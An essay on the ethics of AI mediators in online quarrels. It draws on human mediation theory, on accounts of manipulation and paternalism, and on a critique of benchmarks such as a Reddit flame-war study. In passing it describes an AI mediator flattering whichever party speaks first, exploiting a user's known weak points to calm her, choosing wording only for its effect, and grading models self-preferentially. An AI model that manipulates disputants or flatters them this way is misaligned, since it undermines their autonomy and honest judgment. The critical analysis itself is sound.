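# Risks of AI mediators in online disputes: manipulation, paternalism and whose fairness they apply

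## What an AI mediator does, and the ethical questions it raises

An AI mediator is a language model that intervenes in a dispute between people to help them settle it, or at least to calm it. Researchers and companies have tried such systems on forum quarrels, complaints between buyers and sellers, messages between separated parents, and political disagreements. The idea comes from human mediation, which has its own professional rules and a long-running debate about what a mediator may do. Most of the ethical questions about AI mediators predate the technology.

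In an invented quarrel on a forum for electric bicycle owners, Marek posts a guide to rebuilding a battery pack from second-hand cells of different makes. Ines, whose garage burned down after a similar pack caught fire, replies that the guide will kill somebody and that Marek is a clueless hack. Marek answers that she is hysterical, that he has ridden on his own pack for two years, and that nobody is forcing her to read the thread. By evening a dozen members have taken sides and nobody is discussing the cells any more.

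A model given this thread would first have to form a view of it, such as that Ines's warning about mismatched cells is sound, that "clueless hack" set Marek off, and that "hysterical" turned a disagreement about batteries into a personal one. The model would then post in the thread or message each of them privately. It might point out that Ines is speaking from her experience of a fire and that Marek gave up a weekend to help strangers, and then ask Marek whether he tested the cells before joining them.

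*Judgment* is the mediator's assessment of whose claims are fair, what triggered the anger and where things escalated. *Steering* is writing messages meant to change how the people in the dispute feel, speak or act. Engineers can build and test the two separately, but ethically each depends on the other. For example, a message that presents a sound safety warning and an insult as equally valid viewpoints implies a judgment that the warning has no more merit than the insult.

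### Mediation, moderation and arbitration

A forum could also handle the dispute between Ines and Marek through moderation or arbitration. A moderator enforces the platform's rules and could delete both insults or lock the thread without anyone's agreement. In arbitration, a third party makes a binding decision. For example, Ines and Marek could agree beforehand to let a respected member rule on whether the guide stays up. A mediator can neither enforce rules nor impose a decision. Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, describes a non-compulsory procedure in which the parties invite or accept an impartial outsider, who helps them identify the issues in dispute and design a solution they can both accept.

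Online systems do not fit easily with the "invite or accept" part of the definition. Stulberg did not insist on an invitation. He noted that mediators outside labour relations often make the first approach, and he thought the worry about ambulance-chasing was not urgent as long as people could turn the offer down. When a mediator telephones, people can decline before hearing anything of substance. But when a model posts straight into a thread, everyone has read its account of the quarrel by the time Ines or Marek can object. A system could ask first, and one that doesn't is closer to moderation than the name "mediator" suggests.

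Human mediators also disagree about how much a mediator should say. The usual terms come from Riskin's *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996), which places mediators on a grid with one axis running from facilitative to evaluative. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk without giving a view, perhaps by asking Ines what would make the guide acceptable to her. An evaluative mediator assesses their claims and proposes terms, and might say that mismatched cells are a fire hazard and suggest a warning at the top of the guide. Wolters Kluwer's *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?* describes mediators applying "evaluative" to other people's practice, rarely as praise, and Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* dismisses the two models as misleading.

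That may well be right about human practice, where the same person does both in an afternoon. The distinction is still useful for machines, because it separates what a system tells the disputants from what it has worked out about them. A model can write only gentle, open questions and still have chosen them based on an assessment that neither disputant sees.

### Neutrality and two kinds of fairness

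Mediation rests on *self-determination*, the principle that the parties, rather than the mediator, decide whether and how to settle. The mediator's neutrality is supposed to protect this principle, but neutrality is not clearly defined. In *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality* (2010), the law professor Izumi identified four elements in a confused literature: the mediator has no conflict of interest, runs an even-handed process, does not push for a particular outcome, and has no bias or favouritism towards any party. Some textbooks use "impartiality" for how the mediator treats the parties and "neutrality" for having no preferred outcome. Working mediators mostly don't make this distinction. In one study Izumi cites, fourteen out of fifteen used the word "impartiality" to define neutrality.

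An AI mediator has no relatives in the dispute and collects no fee, but it can still have a conflict of interest because somebody pays for it. Codes of conduct require human mediators to disclose financial ties that might bias them, and Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, reported that mediators were uneasy about taking fees only from the parties who could afford them. A model on a commercial forum is run for the forum's owner, who has no reason to favour Ines over Marek but may well prefer a quiet thread to a correct one, or want both members to keep posting. A disputant could easily miss this interest in how the dispute ends.

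*Procedural fairness* concerns whether the process treats the parties even-handedly. Izumi's signs of it include roughly equal time with each side and the same enforcement of deadlines and ground rules. *Outcome fairness* concerns whether what people end up with is fair, and even a fair process can produce an unfair outcome. Suppose the model gives Ines and Marek equal space and courtesy, and they agree to disagree. Both are satisfied, but the guide stays up without a warning, and the next person to follow its instructions may lose a garage.

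### Does a mediator answer for the outcome?

Two American academics disagreed about this in the *Vermont Law Review* in 1981, and their exchange still shapes the debate. Susskind, a planner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was writing about disputes over dams, power plants and land. The dominant model was labour mediation, which counts as a success if union and management are pleased with the agreement and it lasts. Susskind thought this standard failed when a deal could hurt people who were not part of the negotiation. A union and an employer know whom they represent and will negotiate again in a few years. But a dispute over a river has many parties, including some who are unorganised or not yet born, and an informal settlement in one valley tends to set a precedent for the next.

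So Susskind gave mediators wide duties. They should ensure that absent people with a stake are represented and protected, that agreements are as fair and stable as possible, and that the agreements set good precedents. He thought a mediator should probably refuse a dispute if power is so unequal that the sides are unlikely to reach an agreement they can all accept, and should probably withdraw if one side wants terms that would be unjust to another side or to somebody absent. He accepted that such a mediator would have to intervene more forcefully and might lose the appearance of neutrality. He also held that, for mediators to be accountable, the people they affect must be able to chastise, sue or fire them.

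Stulberg replied that anyone who took on these duties would no longer be mediating. His main example was Wirth, a congressman who had mediated a dispute over a water project near Denver after publicly backing a position that one of the parties held. Susskind had counted Wirth's political "clout" as an asset. Stulberg argued that the parties would hide their fallback positions from such a mediator and wonder whether he had ordered the agenda, or even timed the meetings, to suit the result he favoured. On Stulberg's account, a mediator's influence comes from neutrality, so a mediator who gives up neutrality to pursue good outcomes soon has little influence left.

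Stulberg had two further objections. The first is that a mediator does not know who the absent parties are, what they would have said or what they care about most. Guaranteeing the best overall result would require canvassing every technical option and the preferences of everybody affected. The second is that even a mediator who could identify the right answer has no mandate to hold the parties to it, and claiming one would invite "philosopher-kings" into the affairs of citizens. He advised using some other procedure if mediation protects the public badly.

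Stulberg disclaims responsibility for the result, yet he allows the mediator to put considerable pressure on the parties. He considers a wage negotiation in which the two sides agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. The mediator, he says, should press them on whether it is lawful, whether they would accept it as a rule for everyone, whether their own constituents and the authorities will tolerate it, and whether it really serves their interests. If they persist, the mediator may walk out, but does so as a private moral agent and not as part of the mediator's role. In practice, this leaves the two men closer than their rhetoric suggests, though they still disagree about whether objecting to an unfair deal is part of the job.

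Stulberg and Susskind never settled whether a mediator should be neutral. Stulberg (2012) was still contrasting the neutral mediator with the bully and the philosopher-king, while Susskind had begun calling the intervener the "n+1", one more participant in addition to the *n* parties. More recently, *Neutrality in 2020* questioned whether today's practitioners mean the same thing by neutrality as Stulberg did.

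Replacing the human with a language model changes how strong these arguments are. Stulberg's objection about knowledge gets weaker, at least for some disputes. The absent parties on a forum are its readers, and a model trained on a great deal of text about lithium cells should be able to predict fairly well what a mismatched pack might do to them. His objection about authority gets stronger. Wirth had at least won an election, whereas Ines and Marek chose neither the model nor the company whose notion of fairness shaped its training, and that notion may be influencing thousands of other threads at the same time. His safety valve, that a mediator can walk out as a moral agent, also works less well for a model. It presupposes a conscience separate from the mediator's role, but a developer or operator largely decides in advance when a model will withdraw.

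Susskind's position seems stronger on the battery thread, because a mediator that has identified a fire hazard and then helps two people amicably drop the subject has failed everyone else who reads the page. Stulberg's position seems stronger on whether Marek should apologise for the word "hysterical".

### Anger, and who gets believed

Trina Grillo, a law professor, criticized mediation on different grounds in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). Grillo wrote about California, which required divorcing parents to try mediation before a court would hear a custody dispute. Mediators focus on the future and value cooperation, so a woman who arrives furious about what her husband did learns that her anger is the obstacle. Because mediators discourage blame, she also can't discuss the history that would explain her anger. In one of Grillo's stories, a father, Jerry, promises to return his small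 son at the end of Thanksgiving but keeps him until Christmas, and leaves him during the day at an unlicensed facility that uses corporal punishment. The mediator won't listen to the mother, Linda, and decides that Jerry should have the boy every other month. If Linda refuses, she can expect a recommendation that Jerry get sole custody.

Rosenberg, who had taught a mediation course with Grillo, answered her in *In Defense of Mediation*. He objected that the mediation in Linda's story was malpractice, and that Grillo had put mediators in a double bind by faulting them for silencing anger if they discourage it and for letting it evaporate if they encourage it. He argued that court is worse for an angry woman, since she may speak only when spoken to and risks a reprimand or a contempt charge if she raises her voice. He cited research in which parents who went through mandatory mediation were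 twice as likely to be satisfied with the process and the result as parents who went to court without it. Women, even more than men, said mediation had made them more confident about standing up for themselves.

Rosenberg's best point is the distinction between blame and history. If a father drinks and misses his visits, a mediator can decline to join the mother in calling him a bum, but still record how often he drank and in what circumstances, and help the parents build the visiting schedule around it. This suggests that a decent test of a machine's message is whether it keeps the reason for the anger. "You both clearly care about this hobby" leaves out the fire. A message that mentions the burned garage and asks Marek how he matched his cells includes it, and may well calm the thread just as much.

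The rest of his defence applies less well here. Much of it compares mediation with going to court, which Ines can't do over an insult on a bicycle forum. Her alternatives are to turn to a human moderator, block the other person or keep arguing. Satisfaction scores are also a weak answer to Grillo in particular, because a person who has come to accept that her anger was unreasonable might report being satisfied.

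California law allowed a variant in which the mediator makes a recommendation to the judge if the talks fail. Rosenberg had his own reservations about this, because he thought the power could make mediators less patient and parties more guarded. The online equivalent is a model that soothes a user like Ines and also sends moderators an assessment of her hostility, so she would be wise to be guarded with it.

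Designers have a legitimate reason to dampen anger. *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution*, a study of online mediation, found that expressing anger lowered the settlement rate, partly because it provoked anger from the other side. The effect disappeared when the recipient was especially vulnerable. But if success is measured by settlement rate, Linda's signing a bad custody plan would count as a success, which is roughly what Grillo objected to.

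Izumi worries about what the mediator thinks before trying to soothe anyone. She had watched a small-claims mediation in Michigan between a carpet cleaner, who wanted the unpaid $500 of a $1,000 bill, and a couple who wanted their $500 deposit back because the carpet had stayed wet. The cleaner was white, even-tempered and matter-of-fact. The couple were of Asian descent and spoke with accents, and the husband was angry. The main question was whether they had kept the basement door open, as the cleaner had told them to. They said they had, except briefly while preparing food. The two mediators, both white, never explored this in the private sessions. When they conferred, they simply remarked that the couple had failed to keep the door open. The session ended without agreement in under an hour.

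Izumi, the only observer who was not white, wondered whether race had played a part. Colleagues to whom she described the case attributed it to incompetence, time pressure or an ordinary judgment about who was credible. One anecdote can't show which explanation is right, and she doesn't claim that it can. She draws on psychological research into *implicit bias*, meaning attitudes and stereotypes that affect judgment without a person's awareness, and acknowledges critics who deny that the standard test for it predicts discriminatory behaviour. In *Implicit Bias and Prejudice in Mediation*, Izumi (2017) still holds that mediating without bias is extraordinarily difficult, if not impossible.

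Whatever the psychology, these mediators made a finding of fact even though they were working in the facilitative style. The finding favoured the calm party, and the people it went against had no chance to contest it. A language model's input from a thread includes no faces, but it does include names, grammar, swearing and the phrasing of people writing in a second language, and the model may treat a furious post as unreliable.

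An AI mediator is easier to test for bias than a human one. An auditor can give a model the same dispute a thousand times and change only the names, but nobody can repeat a human mediation with only the parties' accents swapped. This helps disputants only if someone runs the test and the operator acts on the result.

### When a soothing message manipulates

Steering the parties is an ordinary part of a human mediator's craft. Stulberg gives the example of an angry neighbour who demands that the "young hoodlum" next door not play his stereo from eleven at night to seven in the morning. The mediator presents this to the youth as a proposal that he be able to play it every day from seven in the morning to eleven at night, which keeps the hours the same but removes the insult. Others in the profession are more critical of such skills. Coben, in *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial*, describes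 mediators who actively help parties to see the world as the mediators and lawyers do, with settlement as the driving force.

Disputants can also manipulate the mediator. An agenda for mediator training at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York has separate exercises on manipulation by the mediator and manipulation of the mediator. Language models are vulnerable to this because of *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter whoever they are talking to, which could favor the disputant who describes the quarrel first.

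Whether the reworded stereo proposal counts as manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), treat it as hidden influence that steers a person's decision by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Suppose the forum's model has learned from old posts that Ines backs down whenever someone mentions her children, so it adds a remark about family to its message. Ines takes the remark as kindness and never learns why the model included it.

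In work going back to *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argues that beliefs, desires and emotions can fit the facts well or badly, and that to manipulate people is to try to make theirs fit worse, in the manipulator's own view. Other philosophers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason altogether, as a subliminal image would. Noggle's account also covers influence that engages a person's reasoning but misdirects it. For example, someone might send Ines a message saying, truthfully, that two members found her post upsetting, intending guilt about her tone to crowd out a well-founded worry about the cells. The sender need not hide anything, because Ines may see exactly what is going on and still feel guilty.

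Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) describes manipulation as a kind of indifference. The manipulator wants to affect someone and doesn't care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for going along. A company fits this description if it trains its model to pick whatever wording draws the fewest hostile replies, whether that is an explanation or a joke. This is true even if the company announces the practice publicly and doesn't want users to make mistakes, because it doesn't consider whether the wording shows them any reasons.

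Each account has a weakness. Defining manipulation as hidden influence seems to exclude open guilt-tripping, which looks manipulative. Noggle's account depends on what the influencer believes is fitting, so a sincere zealot is less likely to count as manipulative. When the influencer is a model, it is also unclear whether the relevant view is the developer's, the operator's, or one we might attribute to the model itself. Klenk's account is so broad that it could include a host who puts on quiet music after a row at dinner, because the host isn't offering anybody reasons.

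The differences matter most for the message a well-meaning forum would want to send. Suppose the message is labelled as written by an automated mediator to calm the thread, everything in it is true, and the owners sincerely want their members to get on. On the hidden-influence account, this message is mostly not manipulative, though Ines can't tell from the label that the system chose a phrase because of her posting history.

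On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether the situation calls for calm. If Ines is about to publish Marek's home address, soothing her brings her feelings closer to what the facts warrant. If she is as alarmed as a house fire warrants, and the people behind the message know it, soothing her is manipulation even when it is disclosed. On Klenk's account, the answer depends on how the wording was chosen. A message selected purely for its effect on reply counts is manipulative even where calm is warranted, while one written to draw both people's attention to the burned garage and the untested cells is not. A rule requiring disclosure is easy to write, but it only prevents the influence from being hidden.

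### Paternalism, and protecting other people

A message can be paternalistic without being manipulative. The standard account of paternalism is Gerald Dworkin's, which he began in a 1972 article, *Paternalism*, and later refined. On this account, one person acts paternalistically towards another only if they interfere with that person's liberty or autonomy, do so without consent, and do so for that person's own good. If Ines switches on a feature that holds her angry posts for ten minutes, she has consented, so the delay is not paternalistic. If the forum switches it on for her because it expects her to regret what she writes, it has acted paternalistically, though mildly. Dworkin's category of soft paternalism allows a brief interference to find out whether someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily. On a generous reading, the delay might qualify, but rewriting her post without telling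 her would not.

A suggestion that Ines can scroll past hardly interferes with her liberty. People still find such suggestions patronising, and Dworkin's definition of paternalism doesn't quite explain why. Seana Shiffrin has argued for a broader definition, in which the insult lies in substituting one's own judgment for another person's on a matter that is theirs to decide. That fits how it feels when a machine tells someone they seem upset. Ines already knows she is upset, and she thinks she should be.

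Interfering with people to protect someone else is not paternalism, though it may be wrong for other reasons. If the model presses Marek to put a warning on his guide because readers might burn their houses down, he can't complain that it is protecting him against his will. He can demand evidence that the risk is real and object if the remedy goes further than the risk requires, much as he would with a safety inspector. Susskind's concern for absent parties also applies here, and it supports intervening over the batteries far better than over anyone's tone. Other users do have some claim to a thread they can read without encountering abuse, but it is weaker than readers' claim to be protected from fire.

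These reasons are hard to tell apart in practice because any of them can lead to the same intervention. A ten-minute hold on Ines's reply is paternalistic if the forum imposes it to spare her regret, protective if the aim is to spare other members a pile-on, and neither if the owners impose it because advertisers dislike angry pages. Ines would probably see the same notice in every case.

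## A model that judges and calms Reddit flame wars

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, divided an AI mediator's work into judgment and steering and tried to measure how well language models do each. They tested the models on flame wars, long exchanges in which a disagreement turns into personal attacks. The exchanges came from Reddit, a discussion site made up of topic forums called subreddits. The models did roughly what the imagined mediator did for Ines and Marek. The study also raises the question of whose fairness such a system applies, because models carried out nearly every step of the test, from finding the quarrels to grading the answers.

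### From a thread to a score

In Li and colleagues' setup, a model reads a thread of posts by people who disagree, then produces a judgment and a steering message. The message should calm people and bring them back to the source of their disagreement. The model writes it from the thread and, optionally, from the judgment, so it could judge the thread carefully and then post a message that ignores that judgment. Li and colleagues grade the two outputs separately and don't report whether the message is consistent with the judgment.

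The researchers had ChatGPT pick subreddits known for heated debate, then collected 1,834 posts from them on games, lifestyle, religion, social justice, sports and technology. Gemini 2.5, a Google model, scored each post from 0 to 10 for how likely its comments were to contain a flame war, and the researchers kept those scoring 7 or more. Gemini also identified the two users who fought most in each post's comments. The researchers kept every branch of the discussion in which both appeared, including other people's replies, which left 737 threads.

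These steps already involve some judgment. An icily polite quarrel might get a low score from Gemini and be excluded, and Li and colleagues report no check of the scores against human readers. Choosing two main disputants also greatly simplifies some threads, as the technology threads averaged about 33 users each.

For the standard, three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) each proposed five to ten principles for every thread. For the battery quarrel, one might be that the mediator should acknowledge the fire in Ines's garage. GPT-4.1 merged the three lists into a single *principle bank*, P(G). Three trained annotators then read the thread and could keep, edit, delete, merge or add principles, noting their confidence on a scale from 1 to 3. Finally, another model read the bank and the mediator's output and gave an overall score from 1 to 10:

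Score(G) = J_eval(P(G), S(G))

J_eval is the grading model, apparently Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that is weaker than several of the models it graded. The formula covers only the steering message, but the results also include scores for judgments, presumably obtained the same way.

Writing separate principles for each thread is sensible, because a single checklist would reward the same bland message in an argument about football and an argument about police violence. The drawback is that a score of 8 on one thread doesn't measure the same thing as an 8 on another.

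### Twelve models within 0.6 points

The twelve models' average scores ranged from 7.81 for Llama 3.2 3B to 8.41 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues conclude that proprietary models clearly outperform open ones. That is true of the group averages, but GPT-5 scored 8.21, the same as Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Newer models have since replaced the leaders, so the exact ranking now matters less than the method.

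It is hard to say whether 8.41 is a good score, because the researchers didn't score any human-written or deliberately bad messages the same way for comparison. If a message that simply asked everyone to be nice would have scored 7.9, we would read the whole table differently.

All twelve models got their lowest steering score on religion threads, averaging about 7.8, compared with 8.4 on lifestyle threads. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the best and worst models overall. Li and colleagues suggest that models respond more cautiously to sensitive subjects and were trained on more text about games and lifestyle. But stricter principles for the religion threads could produce the same gap. Neutrality may also be harder to achieve in these threads, since telling an atheist and a believer that all faiths deserve respect takes a position in some of their arguments.

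Models that scored well on judgment also tended to score well on steering, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that both draw on the same reasoning abilities. That may be true, but the same grader probably scored both outputs against the same list, so a bias toward polished prose would raise both scores. The correlation is also between models' average scores, so it can't show that any particular message followed from the model's judgment. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model two opposite judgments of the same thread and checking whether its message changes.

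### Simulated users and a missing baseline

To estimate the messages' effects, the researchers had a language model play the users. The model read a thread with the mediator's output inserted at a suitable point and predicted the replies. In some runs the inserted text was the judgment itself, so the simulated users read an assessment of who had argued unfairly.

The results cover only the six open models. The toxicity measure, a rate of negative words, ranged from 25.4 to 39.9 depending on the mediator. Argumentativeness varied only from 6.0 to 6.4, and the measure of excessive capital letters was 0.30 for all six. Li and colleagues conclude that mediation reduces toxicity, but their table has no row for threads without a mediator, so it can rank the mediators but can't show whether any of them made the simulated users less toxic or more.

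Their method describes comparing each simulated thread with the original, but the table doesn't include those numbers. Even if it did, the comparison would mix the effect of the mediator's message with the effect of replacing real people with a model, which may be more polite than they are. A fairer control would have the same simulator continue the thread without the message.

The paper is also inconsistent about which model played the users. The method description names Qwen3-4B, but the experimental settings name Llama 3 8B. Qwen3-4B was also the mediator with the lowest toxicity, followed by the two other Qwen3 models. If it played the users too, it was writing to a copy of itself, which might explain its result. If Llama 3 8B played the users, a match between mediator and users doesn't explain the result, because the Llama mediators did badly.

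Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, ran the missing control. They simulated disputes with and without a mediator and rated the final level of agreement, S, from 0 to 1. The mediator's score is the share of the remaining disagreement that it closed:

Consensus gain = 100 × (S_mediated − S_unmediated) / (1 − S_unmediated)

If the parties would have reached 0.4 alone and reach 0.6 with the mediator, the gain is 33. GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the eight models, had an average gain of 34.4. Qwen3-30B was among the quickest to step in when agreement fell, but it had the lowest average gain and left the parties slightly worse off in commercial and legal disputes.

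This test is a much better measure of whether a mediator has any effect, but its roles also overlap, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the disputants, powered the evaluator and competed as a mediator. The researchers checked the evaluator against two human experts, and its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.82. They acknowledge that measuring consensus leaves out procedural fairness, trust and emotional repair. The measure also counts it as a success when a person agrees only because they have given up. Other studies, including *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), have used people as the disputants.

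The Reddit study also compares the models' messages with human ones on eleven measures of language. The models' messages were much longer, and they were harder to read by about two standard deviations on a standard readability formula. The human messages contained more questions and used "you" more often, but they also contained more toxic words. The shortage of questions is the most worrying difference for a mediator. A facilitative mediator works largely by asking questions, whereas a model that writes a long statement with few questions is telling the disputants what their quarrel is about.

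The human texts, however, may not have been mediations. Li and colleagues describe a dataset in which trained annotators act as mediators in hostile threads, but the source they cite, *Multilingual Content Moderation* by Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), presents 1.8 million Reddit comments labelled by whether moderators kept or removed them. A wrong citation may explain the mismatch. But if the "human mediators" were ordinary commenters, their simpler writing and greater use of toxic words have little to do with mediation.

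### Whose fairness do the scores measure?

ChatGPT selected the forums, and Gemini selected the threads and the disputants. Three models drafted the standard, a fourth merged their drafts, and a fifth did the grading. Nobody asked the disputants or the subreddits' moderators whether a message was fair to the disputants or would have changed what they wrote next.

One worry is that a model acting as judge will favour the output of related models. Dawei Li and Huan Liu, who co-wrote the Reddit study, had documented a version of this bias in *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025). That study trained small models on answers written by larger ones, then had the larger models judge the results. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 clearly favoured the models trained on their own answers, although GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no such bias when paired. The bias was worse on subjective questions,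 and judging who is being unfair in an argument about religion is highly subjective.

A written standard doesn't remove a model's bias toward its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models grade answers against explicit criteria, some of which a computer program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was their own. On a medical benchmark with criteria written by people, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among several graders reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

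In the flame-war study, though, the evidence that favouritism decided the ranking is weak. The grader was apparently a Llama model, and the two Llama candidates came last. GPT-5 helped write the principles and still did no better than Qwen3-4B. The more serious problem would remain even if every grader were impartial between models. If GPT-5, Gemini and Claude have all learned that a good mediator is balanced, warm and slow to assign blame, the principles they write will tend to reflect that view, and a high score will partly mean that a model has learned the same view, which users of r/atheism or r/football may not share.

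Three trained annotators read every thread and could correct the standard by rewriting any principle or adding a missing one. This is a better safeguard than many model-graded benchmarks have, but its effect is hard to judge because Li and colleagues don't report how many principles the annotators changed or how often they agreed with each other.

Experimental evidence suggests that reviewers defer to a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people sort quotations from community discussions into themes. Without suggestions, majorities of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, majorities adopted 81% to 87% of them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent this. The theme that people based vaccine decisions on data went from 4 appearances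 to 19. GPT-4's measured accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when scored against labels it had influenced, although the model hadn't changed.

Those annotators were crowdworkers, and trained staff may resist suggestions better. Still, noticing that a good principle is missing is harder than deleting a bad one. If all three models left out "asks the user to answer the accusation", an annotator looking at fifteen reasonable items might well approve the list. The annotators could write their own principles before seeing the models', which would show how far the two lists differ. It would be better still if the forum's members wrote them.

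A benchmark's standard can be disputed even when it is stated openly. *CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,661 dialogues about cultural conflicts, including the mediations. It measures success using a six-stage theory of intercultural sensitivity, which runs from denying cultural differences to integrating several perspectives. A mediator succeeds by moving a speaker up this scale, for example towards accepting differences as equally valid. This works for neighbours from Cyprus and Singapore with different ideas of neighbourliness, but much less well for a quarrel over whether a daughter may go to university, because one side may have good reason not to move up the scale.

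Lee and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when to intervene, which the Reddit study left out. Six older models picked the right turn between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. After training on the benchmark, the three smaller open models exceeded 91%. But the researchers had told the simulated speakers when to start disagreeing and counted that turn as the right one, so the trained models may only have learned to recognise the effect of that instruction.

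### One quarrel under three standards

Suppose Leila spends four months making railway stations for an old city-building game and posts them on its subreddit in March. In June, Tom posts "my new station pack". Most of the buildings look identical to hers, down to a sign misspelled "Plaform 2". Leila calls him a thieving liar. Tom replies that he is sorry she is upset, that many people work from the same photographs, and that he hopes the community can stay welcoming. She asks three times where he got the files, in stronger language each time, and he responds by thanking her for her passion.

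A mediator could hold both people to the same standard of civility, assess the merit of Leila's claim, or look for a way to repair the wrong.

| Standard | Judgment | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Equal civility | Leila escalated the quarrel with insults. Tom stayed courteous. | "You both care about this game. Leila, could you raise your concern without the insults? Tom, thank you for your patience." |
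| Merit of the claim | Leila is probably right. Her pack is three months older and both contain the same misspelling. Tom hasn't answered her question. | "Both packs have a sign that says 'Plaform 2', and Leila posted hers in March. Tom, where did your files come from?" |
| Repair of the wrong | Leila has lost the credit for her work, and Tom can restore it easily. | "Tom, would you add Leila's name and a link to her pack? Leila, would that settle it, or do you want his version taken down?" |

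The civility message holds Tom and Leila to the same rule, but the rule is much harder for Leila to follow. Tom already has the credit and the downloads, so staying calm is easy for him. Leila has to argue for what she wants, and when she gets angry the mediator treats her anger as the problem, much as Grillo described in divorce mediation. A measure of toxic words would count "thieving liar" but not Tom's three evasions, and it would fall if Leila gave up and left the subreddit.

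A mediator still has reasons to focus on civility. An insult is directly visible, whereas copying has to be inferred, and the model may be unable to open the files. Tom might have downloaded the stations from somebody who had already removed Leila's name, in which case "thieving liar" is unfair to him. A mediator that publicly backs the accusation could damage the reputation of someone who made an honest mistake. The model might also have reached a different verdict if Tom had told the story first.

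These are reasons to phrase the merit message as a question, as the version in the table does. That version repeats what anyone in the thread can check and asks Tom to explain it. A facilitative mediator could ask the same question without announcing a view, though choosing it still requires judging that Leila's evidence deserves an answer.

A mediator that proposes a repair still has to decide who is right. If Tom made the stations himself, pressing him to credit Leila would be a new wrong. In this thread, the mediator should therefore ask Tom about the files first, then ask him to credit Leila if he has no good answer. It can ask Leila to withdraw "liar" at any stage, as long as that isn't its only request.

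Reddit's own moderators might lean the same way. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) analysed interviews with 32 moderators who between them oversaw 123 subreddits. The moderators valued civility and rational argument, but excluding people who act in bad faith mattered more to them than treating everyone equally. By bad faith they meant repeatedly breaking the rules and refusing to make amends. On that view, Leila could make amends for her insults by taking them back. In a subreddit with a norm about crediting other people's work, a moderator might lose patience with Tom if he kept dodging the question.

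A principle bank could favour any of the three messages, depending on its items. If the main items were about acknowledging both sides and avoiding blame, the civility message would score well, and if one item mentioned the misspelt sign, the merit message would score well. Readers can't tell from an average of 8.41 which kind of fairness the model was good at.

### Earlier systems and the pull towards not taking sides

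*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) presents a GPT-4 prototype for small legal disputes, such as one over a camera that arrives broken. The prototype could suggest a calmer version of a party's angry message, draft a message for a human mediator, or intervene on its own when a party asked it to. Users could send their original message, the rewritten one or an edited version. This left them in control of their words, which matters because the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. In one example, a lender wrote "we are done!" to a friend, and the suggested rewrite included a sentence beginning "As friends".

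GPT-4 had instructions to "remain neutral" and not take sides in its mediation messages, but in the camera dispute it drafted a message telling the seller that part of the responsibility lay in packing the item safely. Westermann and colleagues flagged this as possibly taking the buyer's side. They also worried that a draft might anchor a human mediator to one approach when another would have worked better. A similar effect later appeared among annotators in the labelling experiment.

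*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with people on 50 invented disputes of four messages each. The model and the human annotators each chose from thirteen types of intervention in a Canadian government guide, such as encouraging flexibility or suggesting a break. Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated the model's choices as good as or better than the human ones in 62% of cases, and its messages as good or better in 84%. The human annotators were co-authors of the paper, and neither they nor the evaluators had experience as mediators. None of the people who wrote or judged the messages was a native English speaker. Later models have since overtaken GPT-4o.

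The reason the people lost points has held up better. They often proposed specific solutions or said who was at fault, and the evaluators marked them down because this might not be a mediator's role. In one dispute, A asks B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refuses and mocks A. The human message told B to delete it because keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o proposed that B post an image they both found funny instead, and the evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message.

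The human's legal claim may have been too confident, since laws on photographs vary by place. But GPT-4o's proposal responds to A's objection by suggesting a search for a better joke, and it gives B a say in what replaces the picture. An evaluator who cares most about merit or repair would probably have chosen differently. When a test counts naming a fault as a mistake, models that avoid naming faults will look like better mediators.

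### Starting from the community's own rules

In *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*, Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025) argue that earlier systems relied mostly on the text of the discussion and the positions people took in it. Their proposed mediator would also learn about the community's goals, norms and expectations, and about the members' experience, roles and relationships. It would alternate between explaining where the dispute stands and helping the group make progress, gathering and processing this information each time.

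The researchers chose Wikipedia, whose editors document their rules at length, and interviewed 14 of them. Each editor thought aloud while reading a real discussion, summarized it and then reviewed an AI-written summary. From the interviews, the researchers identified 13 elements that editors considered important, including usernames, assessments of sources, editors' behaviour and broken rules. The AI summaries often left out the elements specific to the community. Such a summary might present an argument over a source's reliability as a clash of personalities.

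In Leila's case, such a mediator would check whether the subreddit lets people reuse each other's work and whether it requires credit. It might also know that Tom joined last week, or that he had a similar dispute in January. This information is directly relevant to who is right, and a model that sees only the thread wouldn't have it. But it also gives the mediator a file on each disputant, which it could use to work out which remark would make Leila back down.

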